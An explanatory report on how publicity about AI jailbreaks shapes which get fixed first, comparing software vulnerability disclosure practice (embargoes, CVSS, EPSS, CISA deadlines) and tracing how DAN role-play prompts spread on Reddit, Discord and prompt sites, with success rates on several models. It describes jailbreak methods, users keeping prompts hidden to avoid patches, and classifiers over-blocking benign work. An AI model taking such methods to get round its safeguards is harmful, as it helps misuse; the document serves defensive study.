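# How public disclosure of AI jailbreaks affects which ones get fixed first

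## Jailbreaks, fixes and what decides the order of fixing

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards by disguising a forbidden request or surrounding it with other text. Developers train chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude to refuse requests for help with things like cyberattacks or chemical weapons. Many also run classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. Hobbyists, academics, paid testers and criminals all look for jailbreaks, and a developer that hears of several in the same week has to decide which to fix first. A reported flaw's place in that queue is its remediation priority.

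When somebody posts a jailbreak publicly, the model's developer has two separate reasons to fix it quickly. More people can use it, and the developer comes under pressure to do something visible. That pressure can be strong even when the jailbreak poses little danger, which complicates the decision about what to fix first.

Developers are unlikely ever to run out of jailbreaks to fix. A model learns from examples when to answer and when to refuse. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a briefing from the think tank CNAS, argues that no set of examples settles this for every case, so some gap always remains for an attacker to find.

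### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, sorts jailbreaks by what they unlock. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which leaves what it calls a safety margin around the dangerous ones. A minor jailbreak gets a user only into that margin, where the model does some routine security task that the classifier would have blocked out of caution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific harmful behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them.

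Anthropic published these categories while arguing that every jailbreak reported so far in its model Claude Fable 5 was minor, including the one that had led to the model's withdrawal that June. The company therefore had an interest in having a lowest category. The distinction is still useful, because a request can trigger a classifier without being dangerous.

Universal jailbreaks worry developers most. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, most of them at Anthropic) explains that someone without training who wants to make a weapon needs help with many steps and cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one, so a jailbreak that works only once is little use to them. The paper therefore defines a universal jailbreak as one that reliably works on the vast majority of queries in a domain and draws out detailed, specific answers.

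The share of harmful requests a jailbreak must answer to count as successful varies between tests. In one contest, a winning entry had to answer all ten test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The research nonprofit FAR.AI requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). A jailbreak that answered eight questions in ten could therefore pass FAR.AI's test but fail the contest's.

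The same caution applies to attack success rate, the share of attempts in which a jailbreak draws out the forbidden answer, as judged by a stated test. Kumari, in the November 2026 newspaper guide *Explained*, reports that classifiers cut the rate from 86% to 4.4% on a set of 10,000 jailbreak prompts for Claude 3.5 models, which date from 2024. Results since then vary widely between developers. In July 2026 FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks against each of four leading models and found 448 universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and none in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Within a week, Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026) that a universal jailbreak had drawn cyberattack help from GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI's result of zero for that model therefore applied only to one search with one set of techniques.

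### What a developer can change

The crudest fix is to block a string, using a rule that rejects any message containing a certain piece of text or a pattern close to it. The rule needs no training run, so it ought to be the quickest change available. It stops everyone who pastes the prompt word for word, but anyone who rewords the prompt gets through. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) names pattern filters of this sort as a layer the company might add if public jailbreaks became too common.

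Updating a classifier covers more attacks, because the classifier can learn to recognise a family of attacks from a few examples. In the procedure Anthropic described, staff have a language model write many variations on the reported jailbreak, then train the classifier on them. A new classifier takes 30 to 40 minutes to make and one or two hours to evaluate, though deploying it can add days. Overall, the company expected to fix most such jailbreaks in one to ten days.

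It tested the method on about 16,000 prompts from an earlier red-teaming exercise (red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Training the classifier on variations of the earlier half of the prompts cut the attack success rate on the later half from 11% to 0.53%. Splitting the prompts by date was sensible because developers also have to use past attacks to prepare for future ones. But both halves came from the same exercise, in which people attacked the same system for the same prize money, and Anthropic itself expected some new methods to get round such updates altogether.

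Retraining the model teaches it to refuse the new trick even where no filter catches it. It is harder to say how quickly this happens. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that adds every newly reported jailbreak to the training data of both the model and its classifiers and updates them every 24 hours, an interval that is a design assumption. Anthropic allowed weeks to months for attacks that expose a basic weakness and require a new kind of defence.

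Suspending an account blocks its user but leaves the jailbreak working for everyone else. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. A developer can ban an account as soon as it notices the abuse, and identity checks make it harder for the same person to return. Bans work well against one persistent attacker but do very little against ten thousand people trying a jailbreak they saw on social media.

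Withdrawing the model is the broadest measure and can be the fastest. Anthropic cut off Claude Fable 5 for all customers on 12 June 2026, the day it received a US government order, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Withdrawal also stops every harmless use, which is why Clymer and colleagues reserved restricted access for extreme cases.

Smaller fixes also hurt harmless use. When Anthropic ran the classifier update described above, wrongful blocks on datasets such as a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, or about one extra block for every 28 questions. The effect looks much smaller in ordinary traffic, which contains far less advanced biology. Sharma and colleagues measured 0.38 percentage points more refusals there with their classifiers than without, roughly one in 260. A hasty fix therefore mostly hurts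 people whose legitimate work is closest to the forbidden subject. After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic trained a classifier that, by its own count, stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it admitted that the classifier also flagged more routine coding and debugging. Developers can reverse some of this harm later, as when Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026 to block many fewer benign requests.

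### Severity, exploit likelihood and a worked example

Severity is how much harm a flaw could do if someone used it. Kumari reports that Microsoft advises judging it by consequences, not by the technique alone. The same prompt might make a plain chatbot write an offensive paragraph but let an attacker steal data through an AI agent with access to a company's files.

Exploit likelihood is the probability that someone will use the flaw to do harm within a stated period. The industry's newer rating schemes keep the two apart, and Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes one that does. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply:

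expected harm = severity × exploit likelihood

Suppose a developer has two open reports. One describes a severe jailbreak that a single researcher has found and told nobody else about. The other describes a mild jailbreak that thousands of people are copying from each other. The figures below are invented and show harm over one month in arbitrary units. The figure for the mild jailbreak is the total from everyone who uses it.

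| Invented figures | Severe jailbreak | Mild jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Severity (harm if exploited) | 1,000 | 10 |
| Exploit likelihood while the severe one is private | 0.1% | 90% |
| Expected harm while the severe one is private | 1 | 9 |
| Exploit likelihood after someone posts the severe one | 10% | 90% |
| Expected harm after someone posts the severe one | 100 | 9 |

While the researcher keeps the severe jailbreak private, the mild one should be fixed first, even though the severe one could do a hundred times the damage. Once someone posts the severe jailbreak, it should be fixed first, although its severity hasn't changed. It overtakes the mild one as soon as its exploit likelihood passes 0.9%, so a rise to 10% is more than enough.

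The rule leaves out how long each fix takes, which can matter as much as publicity. Suppose the developer has one team, the severe jailbreak needs ten days of work on a classifier, and a string block fixes the mild one in a day. Suppose also that the expected harm is spread evenly over a 30-day month. After the posting, fixing the mild one first leaves the severe one open for an extra day, which adds 3.3 units of expected harm. Fixing the severe one first leaves the mild one open for ten extra days, which adds 3 units. The two orders are nearly tied, although the jailbreaks' expected harms differ by a factor of eleven. An outsider who saw the mild, viral prompt fixed first could not tell from the order alone whether the company was responding to publicity or doing the quicker job first.

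Clymer and colleagues worked out a fuller version of the multiplication. They write the yearly risk as

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

where *a* is the expected number of attempts to cause a disaster, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *f(t)* describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and *p(t)* is the chance of success after spending time *t*. The integral is just the average chance of success over all attackers. Safeguards enter the formula as lost time. If someone would need ten weeks of the model's help, and spends another twenty weeks hunting for jailbreaks, they reach at week thirty the chance of success they would otherwise have had at week ten, and many will have given up by then. Posting a universal jailbreak hands those twenty weeks back to everybody.

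They also simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats all safeguards. With their example settings, risk took three months to exceed the acceptable level, so a one-month deadline for fixing the jailbreak looked comfortable. But they acknowledge that a month would be far too slow for the kinds of harm an attacker could cause in a few days. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak's release changes neither the number of attempts nor their timing. That assumption is questionable for a jailbreak in the news, which might well attract people who had never thought of trying.

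Nobody has good numbers to put into either formula. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it could not confidently quantify the risk of an AI-assisted catastrophe, and chose a mostly qualitative standard for its safeguards. Clymer and colleagues reply that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. They have a point about ranking, because the developer only needs to know which of two products is larger, and in the example above any posted likelihood from 1% upwards gives the same answer. Under Anthropic's 2025 plan, the choice and timing of a response depended on several factors, including whether the jailbreak was widely known, how well and how broadly it worked, what resources a fix would take, and how the fix would affect legitimate users. The company gave no weights for these factors.

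### How a jailbreak becomes known

In a private report, the finder tells only the developer about the jailbreak. A non-disclosure agreement can permanently bar the finder from disclosing it to anyone else. Coordinated disclosure also starts in private, but the finder and the developer agree on a date after which the finder may publish. This waiting period, called an embargo, usually lasts a few months in software security, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. In full publication, the finder releases the technique in a paper or a post without waiting for a fix. In viral spread, users copy a prompt, alter it and pass it on until no author could withdraw it.

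CNAS distinguishes between publishing a jailbreak technique and publishing a prompt. Readers can copy and paste a prompt, but they still have to do some work to use a technique from its description.

A jailbreak that has only been reported privately can still have high discoverability, the security term for how easily an attacker can obtain a technique. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that some of the attacks that worked in FAR.AI's tests used parts from public forums and code repositories, which a person could find in about fifteen minutes. If one researcher can assemble a jailbreak from such parts, others can too. The 0.1% in the invented example would then be far too low, and the developer would be wrong to let the private report wait.

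Still, posting a jailbreak generally makes exploitation more likely, and much more so when people who want to do harm lack the skill to find one themselves. Anthropic based its 2025 safeguards on that view. Its top-ranked threat was a highly effective universal jailbreak that anyone could find with an ordinary internet search. It thought an attacker was much less likely to find one alone, because bounty hunters and people who post jailbreaks for fun would probably find it too, and the company would hear about it. Anthropic's forecast for its own product was that such jailbreaks would be publicly available on one day in every five to ten, or less often.

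Publicity also raises the pressure to act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave compare two Anthropic programmes. The one for jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological and nuclear weapons requires a non-disclosure agreement, while the newer one for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 is open to anyone and allows coordinated publication. They think outside pressure explains the difference better than severity does, because the cyber programme followed the withdrawal of Fable 5. The timing fits, but a company might also have sound reasons to be more secretive about weapons than about software flaws, and two programmes at one company are not enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

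The two effects often occur together, as they do when someone posts the severe jailbreak in the example. But another thousand screenshots of the mild one would add to the pressure on its developer and barely change its exploit likelihood, which is already 90%.

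## What software security had learned about disclosure and attacks

Software companies dealt with both effects of publicity for decades before anyone jailbroke a chatbot. For many software flaws, there are records of when the flaw became public, when the software's maker fixed it and when attackers used it, so researchers can measure things they can still only guess at for jailbreaks.

### From secrecy to deadlines

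In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. Administrators had no central place to report what they were seeing, so the US defence research agency DARPA funded one at Carnegie Mellon University, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). CERT/CC passed reports of flaws privately to the software's makers and usually published an advisory once a fix was ready. It has since also coordinated some jailbreak reports.

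Many finders complained that this gave vendors no reason to hurry. Some began posting flaws to open mailing lists such as Bugtraq, which started in 1993, whether or not a fix existed. Supporters of this practice, called full disclosure, knew it would lead to more attacks. Bilge and Dumitras (2013) point out in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* that supporters were counting on those attacks to make vendors patch.

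The compromise was coordinated disclosure with a fixed deadline. In 2000, CERT/CC announced that it would publish flaws after 45 days, whether or not a patch was available. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in both Google's and other companies' software, chose 90 days when it started in 2014, and that became the usual deadline. Since 2021, Project Zero has waited another 30 days before publishing the details if the vendor patches the flaw in time. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets only seven days to fix it.

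A disclosure deadline puts pressure on the vendor while the technique is still secret. In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announces the affected vendor and product within a week of reporting a flaw, but gives no technical details. Customers can then press the vendor for a fix, and attackers learn very little.

### What disclosure does to attacks

A zero-day attack uses a flaw that nobody has yet disclosed publicly. Such attacks are hard to count because defenders don't know what to look for, so Bilge and Dumitras started with flaws that had since become public. They found the malicious files that the antivirus company Symantec had linked to each flaw, then used records that began in 2008 to check when those files had first appeared on 11 million real computers. If a file had appeared before its flaw was disclosed, they had found a zero-day attack.

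They found 18 such flaws, which attackers had used for an average of 312 days before disclosure. Secrecy kept most of the attacks small, and attacks on 15 of the 18 flaws hit fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. After disclosure, the volume of attacks grew up to 100,000-fold.

The figure of 100,000 is the top of the range and comes from counting new malicious files, not victims. Criminals often repackage one attack as many files, although Bilge and Dumitras doubt that repackaging explains such a large rise. The sample also contains only flaws that somebody already had a working attack for, so other criminals had something to copy. Disclosing a flaw that nobody has learned to exploit might have a much smaller effect.

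Among flaws that attackers began exploiting only after disclosure, 42% were exploited within 30 days. Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute found in *Prioritization to Prediction* (2018) that exploitation was about seven times as likely when attack code had been published. Part of that difference is probably selection, since people tend to write attack code for popular software, which criminals would want to attack anyway.

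Even a fix can disclose a flaw, because it shows attackers which code was wrong. Shehada and Qian (2026), in *Aftershock*, gave AI agents the public fixes for flaws in Linux, on which Android is built. For some of the flaws, the agents produced working attacks on Android within hours. Fixes for those flaws took a median of 181 days to reach Google's Pixel phones. That median understates the delay, because it covers only the eight combinations of flaw and phone that Google patched during the study, not those still waiting. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers has an advantage, because its users don't have to install the fixes.

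Attacks can also rise before disclosure. GreyNoise's *The internet changes before the advisory drops* describes 104 surges of activity aimed at network equipment over 103 days. In 68 cases, the equipment's vendor disclosed a flaw a median of 11 days later. GreyNoise, which sells this kind of data, tested whether the pattern could be coincidence and concluded that it was not. But it matched surges to vendors, and a large vendor discloses flaws so often that a surge may have been unrelated to the disclosure that followed.

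Schneier on Security's *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (2024) quotes a similar finding from the Five Eyes governments, that most of the flaws attackers used most often in 2023 were first exploited as zero-days, up from less than half in 2022. Yet attackers still had the most success in the two years after disclosure. Secrecy delays other attackers but gives little protection against the most capable ones.

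### What disclosure does to patching

Supporters of full disclosure were right that publicity makes vendors patch faster. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, studied patch times using records from CERT/CC and the website SecurityFocus. At any given moment, a vendor that had not yet patched a flaw was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch if the flaw was public. Vendors also patched severe flaws sooner.

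Bilge and Dumitras likewise write that vendors treat flaws as more urgent when they are public or about to be. They support this with the finding that 80% of 2007's flaws had been discovered more than 30 days before disclosure. This evidence is less convincing, because it shows that the wait before disclosure was often long but not what ended it.

The number of attacks before a patch is roughly the daily rate multiplied by the number of days. If publicity makes the patch arrive two and a half times sooner, it reduces the total only if it multiplies the daily rate by less than two and a half. Most of the increases that Bilge and Dumitras measured were far larger. On these figures, immediate publication seems to do more harm than good for any single flaw, though a vendor that expects it might write safer software. Setting the vendor a deadline can achieve most of the speed without the extra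 attacks, provided the vendor meets it.

Publicity also can't make a difficult repair easy. *Talos* (Huang, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2017) examined 131 flaws in five open-source programs and found that patches arrived an average of 52 days after disclosure. Developers patched 43.4% of the flaws within a week but took more than 30 days to patch another 33.3%. One program averaged nine days and another 73.

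Huang and colleagues could follow the patching of 21 of the flaws through bug reports. Eight of those took more than a day to patch, and writing the patch took 89% of that time. Nine of the 21 needed between two and six attempts. In one case the last attempt came 96 days after the first, and a tester was still finding bugs in the patch late in the process.

Users can sometimes protect themselves while they wait for a fix by switching off the faulty feature. Huang and colleagues found a setting that did this for only about a quarter of the flaws they checked, and the setting often switched off other features too. In one web server, a flaw affected one login method, but the only available setting disabled all of them.

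### Scoring severity and likelihood

People now report tens of thousands of software flaws a year, far more than any organisation can fix at once. Each publicly catalogued flaw gets an identifier called a CVE number, and several rating systems help defenders decide which flaws to fix first.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the oldest such system in common use, rates severity from 0 to 10. In version 4.0, released in 2023, an analyst first records whether the attack works over a network, how complicated it is, what conditions and account privileges it needs, and whether a victim must do something such as open a file. The analyst then rates the damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the vulnerable system and of any systems beyond it. A published method, based on experts' comparisons of different combinations of answers, converts the analyst's answers into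 a score. Scores of 9.0 and above count as critical.

News coverage doesn't change this base score. An analyst can add a rating for known exploitation, but if nobody does, the score is calculated as if attackers are already using the flaw. Adding the rating can therefore lower the score but not raise it. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) cites research finding that choosing flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing them at random.

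The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) instead estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, version 3 was a machine-learning model that used about 1,400 signals and updated its scores daily. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* announced version 5 for 15 June 2026 and claimed a 23% improvement over the previous model, though Empirical's staff helped create EPSS.

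Each EPSS score comes with a percentile, and GitHub (2024) shows both in its database of flaws. It gives the example of a 90.534% score at the 95th percentile, which means that the flaw has about a 91% chance of exploitation within 30 days and that 95% of other flaws are less likely to be exploited. The two numbers are easy to confuse, but a flaw at a high percentile may still have only a small chance of exploitation, because attackers ignore most flaws.

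CVSS and EPSS can rank the same two flaws in opposite orders. Cisco Talos' *Less panic patching more precision* contrasts a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.8 that nobody exploits with one scored 7.2 that attackers started exploiting that morning. The EPSS figures below are invented to complete the example.

| | Flaw A | Flaw B |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS score | 9.8 | 7.2 |
| EPSS probability | 0.2% | 90% |
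| Place in a queue sorted by CVSS | 1st | 2nd |
| Place in a queue sorted by EPSS | 2nd | 1st |

Flaw B is 450 times as likely to be exploited as flaw A, so A should be fixed first only if exploiting it would do more than 450 times as much harm. CVSS scores can't show whether it would, because they rank flaws and do not measure damage, so a 9.8 does not mean 36% more harm than a 7.2. A hospital with flaw A in its ventilators and flaw B in its canteen menu system could reasonably fix A first, but it would have to compare the harms itself.

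### From scores to deadlines

The US cybersecurity agency CISA started its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV) in 2021. The catalogue lists a flaw only if it has a CVE number, reliable evidence of real attacks and a clear remedy, so published attack code alone doesn't qualify it. An accompanying directive, BOD 22-01, gave federal agencies deadlines for fixing everything in the catalogue. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) gives these as 14 days for newer flaws and six months for older ones. Tod Beardsley, who led a vulnerability response section at CISA before he joined the security company runZero, says that in practice most deadlines were two or three weeks, but a few were one or three days, for reasons CISA did not explain.

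An entry in the KEV catalogue also doesn't show how common the attacks are. The catalogue would include both a flaw that spies used against three embassies and one that criminals used across much of the internet. According to Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*, half of all known exploited flaws never turn up in more than 0.02% of organisations, and fewer than 5% reach more than one organisation in ten.

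Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a decision tree instead of a score. Carnegie Mellon created it with CISA in 2019, and CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* explains how it works. A software maker answers four questions about a flaw:

- Is there no sign of exploitation, a public demonstration of how to exploit it, or evidence of real attacks?
- How useful is it to an attacker, given the effort involved?
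- Does it give an attacker partial or total control of the software?
- Could it seriously affect public safety?

The answers lead to one of four decisions, ranging from deferring the fix to dropping normal work for it. CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* describes the agency's own version, which uses slightly different questions and calls its four outcomes Track, Track*, Attend and Act.

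In the software maker's decision tree, publicity matters when it includes a working method of exploiting the flaw. Posting one changes the answer to the first question and may move the flaw up the queue. Publicity has the opposite effect at CERT/CC, which declines a report that is already public unless the flaw involves several suppliers, is very useful to attackers and poses a significant risk to public safety. The two policies are compatible because a coordinator has less to contribute once a flaw is public.

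CISA (2026) turned this approach into binding deadlines on 10 June 2026, when it issued BOD 26-04 to replace the earlier directive. Each deadline depends on whether the flaw is in KEV, whether outsiders can reach the affected system over a public network, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and whether they would gain total control. The deadlines below come from CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*.

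| System and attack | Not in KEV, partial control | Not in KEV, total control | In KEV, partial control | In KEV, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither exposed nor automatable | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 14 days | 14 days |
| Exposed only | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check |
| Automatable only | 60 days | 60 days | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check |
| Exposed and automatable | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days and forensic check |

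The forensic check is a search for signs that somebody has already broken in. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* explains that deadlines change with the facts, so an agency can gain time by taking a system off the internet. According to FedRAMP (2026), the government's programme for approving cloud services, agencies must follow the deadlines from 7 December 2026.

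These rules can reverse the order of the two example flaws again. Suppose both are on exposed systems. Attackers could automate an attack on A and take total control, but nobody has done so. B is in KEV, but it gives only partial control and can't be automated. The agency must fix A within three days and B within 14, although EPSS ranks B far higher. The directive doesn't use EPSS scores, and it sets the shorter deadline for a flaw like A even if nobody has exploited it yet.

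None of the four questions is about publicity, so news coverage alone doesn't change a deadline. Attack code posted online shortens a deadline only if it leads to real attacks or shows that attackers can automate the whole process. The rules also let agencies concentrate on the most urgent flaws. Tenable reports that when CISA tried the rules at one large agency, about 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group and over 60% could wait for the next upgrade.

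The system depends on people assessing flaws and then fixing them. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin from disclose.io, reports that US government auditors found more than 27,000 flaws awaiting analysis in the national vulnerability database at the end of 2025. According to Verizon figures cited by Tenable, organisations fully fixed only 26% of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) that year, down from 38% the year before.

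### Attention as a predictor of attacks

Social media attention can help predict which software flaws attackers will exploit, but the amount of attention is a poor guide. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of Social Media* (Sabottke, Suciu and Dumitras, 2015) compared tweets that mentioned CVE numbers with Symantec's records of real attacks. Attackers had exploited only a small fraction of the flaws that people tweeted about. A defender who treated every much-discussed flaw as an emergency would have raised many false alarms.

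The tweets became more useful when a machine-learning model also used their wording, information about who had posted them and what was already known about the flaw. The model gave far fewer false alarms than CVSS scores and detected exploitation a median of two days before existing datasets recorded it. Some of the most valuable tweets came from people describing attacks they had seen, and a few such reports can be better evidence of danger than thousands of reposts of a headline. Sabottke and colleagues also warned that an attacker could mislead such a system by posting false reports, a risk for anyone who ranks fixes by online attention.

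### Embargoes when everyone has the same tools

Coordinated disclosure assumes that an attacker is unlikely to find a reported flaw during the embargo. In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who helps run open-source projects, questioned that assumption on oss-security, a public mailing list for open-source security. His projects had received a flood of reports produced with AI tools, and he suspected that anyone else with similar tools could find the same flaws. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) also worried that AI companies might train on what users typed, so that a secret flaw could appear in somebody else's chat. He was tempted to give up embargoes for flaws found with AI, but also asked whether shorter ones would be enough.

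A day later Clemens Lang, of Red Hat's cryptography team, said that independent groups using AI were already sending his team duplicate reports of the same flaw while it was under embargo. Bachmeyer (2026), replying in the same thread that May, argued that maintainers should treat such flaws as public from the start. He wrote that working in secret delays a patch, and that the delay has no benefit if a criminal has run the same tool. Another participant pointed to maintainers of the Linux kernel and of several widely used DNS servers who seemed to be reaching similar conclusions.

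The main objection came from an account called ROI AI, which Bachmeyer suspected was an AI system promoting a product. It argued that public reports help attackers and force volunteers to work to someone else's schedule. It also doubted that duplicates were common, because it had reported about a dozen flaws to one project and no one had called any of them a duplicate. Bachmeyer replied that many maintainers had stopped answering AI-generated reports, so their silence was weak evidence that the flaws were new.

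The objection has some force regardless of who wrote it. Duplicate reports show that a few other people can find a flaw, not that everyone knows about it. In Bilge and Dumitras's data, attackers knew about all 18 flaws before disclosure, but most of the attacks stayed small until the flaws became public. An embargo can therefore be useful even when some attackers already know about the flaw.

However, that evidence dates from before 2012, when few people had the skill to turn a flaw into an attack. If AI tools let many criminals find and exploit a flaw independently, attacks could become widespread without any disclosure, and the delay that Bachmeyer complains about would do more harm. Stanley's idea of shorter embargoes would limit that harm while keeping the flaw from attackers who haven't found it. How short they should be depends on how quickly attackers rediscover flaws, which can't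 be measured directly from duplicate reports because criminals don't report the flaws they find.

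## DAN and the spread of jailbreak prompts from Reddit and Discord, 2022 to 2023

The first people to jailbreak ChatGPT published their prompts without an embargo. They began posting them on Reddit and the chat platform Discord as soon as OpenAI released the chatbot on 30 November 2022, and some wanted the largest audience they could get. Their best-known prompt, DAN (short for "Do Anything Now"), asked ChatGPT to play a character who didn't have to follow OpenAI's rules.

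### How DAN reached the press

A college student using the name walkerspider posted the first DAN prompt in December 2022. Getahun (2023), who interviewed him for *Breaking ChatGPT*, reports that he spent about an hour and a half testing the prompt. The student had seen people on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT making "evil" versions of the chatbot and wanted a neutral one, because he thought OpenAI's restrictions also blocked things they shouldn't.

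Other users rewrote the prompt and numbered their versions. DAN 5.0 appeared on 4 February 2023, and DAN 6.0 and a "Simple DAN" both followed on 7 February. Vice compared the process to an arms race, with users writing new DAN prompts as OpenAI made earlier ones ineffective. By 7 February, three days after DAN 5.0 appeared, OpenAI seemed to have added more filters. The company declined to comment, so it isn't clear what it had changed or whether DAN was the reason.

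DAN 5.0 included mock threats against the chatbot, and Know Your Meme attributes the attention it received partly to this sadistic tone. A tweet about it on 5 February got almost 7,300 likes in a day. CNBC covered the jailbreak on 6 February, two days after the forum post. Newsio reprinted the report as *ChatGPT's 'jailbreak' tries to make the A.I. break its own rules* (2023).

It was much less clear that DAN 5.0 worked. In *How To 'Jailbreak' ChatGPT With The DAN 5.0 Prompt*, Gorrell wrote that for every Reddit comment claiming success, two said the prompt had failed. When he tried it himself, he couldn't get ChatGPT to help him steal sweets from a petrol station. The successes were mostly mild. The prompt author's own examples included a claim that the Earth looks purple from space and a statement endorsing discrimination, which was offensive but could have been written by anyone without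 a chatbot.

SessionGloomy, the Reddit user who wrote DAN 5.0, told Getahun that he wanted to see whether he could get past the filters and how popular his post would be compared with those of other DAN makers. The creator of DAN 6.0 told Vice that he wanted to draw attention to ChatGPT's political biases and to help programmers improve it by exposing its failures. His aim of helping programmers resembles the old argument for full disclosure of software flaws.

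An OpenAI spokesperson told Metz (2023), in *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts*, that the company encouraged people to push the limits of its models and learned from what they did, but might suspend or ban those who kept breaking its rules. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, thought people would have less need to jailbreak ChatGPT once OpenAI gave them more control over it, according to Pero, in *Meet the Jailbreakers Hypnotizing ChatGPT Into Bomb-Building*. If he was right, DAN was popular partly because ChatGPT's refusals annoyed people, and OpenAI could have made DAN less popular by allowing more harmless requests.

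### From a few authors to a large audience

People could use DAN without understanding how it worked, by pasting the prompt into ChatGPT and adding a question. In early 2023 Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student, made this easier with a website called Jailbreak Chat, where he collected prompts from Reddit and other forums and added some of his own. As Metz describes, visitors could submit more prompts and vote on how well each one worked. The votes saved newcomers from testing dozens of prompts themselves and gave OpenAI a list of the prompts that people thought worked best.

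*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traces the spread of jailbreak prompts. It covers 15,140 prompts that people shared between December 2022 and December 2023, and classes 1,405 of them as jailbreaks.

| Where they looked | Prompts | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Three Reddit forums | 1,055 | 425 |
| Six Discord servers | 1,106 | 469 |
| Three prompt-sharing websites | 12,763 | 509 |
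| Two public datasets | 216 | 2 |
| Total | 15,140 | 1,405 |

The proportions in the table don't measure how common jailbreaks were on each platform, because on r/ChatGPT, for example, Shen and colleagues extracted only the jailbreaks. They identified jailbreaks mostly by users' labels, such as a "Jailbreak" tag, and counted every prompt from r/ChatGPTJailbreak as a jailbreak. Three people then labelled a random sample of 400 prompts and agreed with each other almost perfectly. This suggests that the distinction between jailbreaks and ordinary prompts is clear, but it doesn't measure how often the three agreed with the users' tags.

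Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 632 did so only once. Another 28 shared jailbreaks over more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each, for a total of about 250, or nearly a fifth of all the prompts. The most active account posted 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days and quickly adapted its prompts to newer models. The potential audience was far larger than the group sharing prompts. r/ChatGPT had 2.3 million members, of whom only 147 appear in the data as having shared a jailbreak there.

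To find variants of the same prompt, Shen and colleagues compared every pair of prompts by the number of character edits needed to turn one into the other. They linked the pairs that were similar enough and used an algorithm to sort the linked prompts into 131 groups. They call these groups of similar texts communities, and one account could contribute to several. About nine in ten groups had fewer than nine prompts. These small groups typically involved two accounts and lasted 42 days, while the larger ones involved 24 accounts and lasted 208 days.

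The family of jailbreak prompts that includes the original DAN was the earliest and most widespread. In the data, it runs from 8 January to October 2023, when people stopped sharing new versions, perhaps because OpenAI kept patching them. It actually began earlier, since walkerspider posted the original in December 2022. The collection has no jailbreaks from r/ChatGPT before February 2023, so some of its other starting dates are probably late too.

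Prompts usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached prompt-sharing websites an average of 23 days later. Until August 2023, most of each month's jailbreaks came from Reddit and Discord, but from September more than three quarters came from websites, especially FlowGPT. Jailbreak Chat had stopped updating by then. Users of the newer sites had begun to offer models with a jailbreak already applied, so visitors no longer had to paste the prompt.

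Users of one family of jailbreak prompts asked each other to keep the prompts off public platforms to avoid detection, evidently because they expected publicity to lead to a fix. The prompts took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. A developer that watched only the public sites would have learned about them more than three months late.

### Success on six models

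Shen and colleagues tested 55 prompts, five from each of the 11 largest families. They combined each prompt with 390 questions on 13 subjects that OpenAI's usage policy restricted and tried each combination five times, for a total of 107,250 attempts per model. They used an AI model to label whether each response answered the question, and its labels matched human labels for about 90% of the 400 responses they checked.

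| Model (developer) | Answered without a jailbreak | Average with a jailbreak | With the best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |
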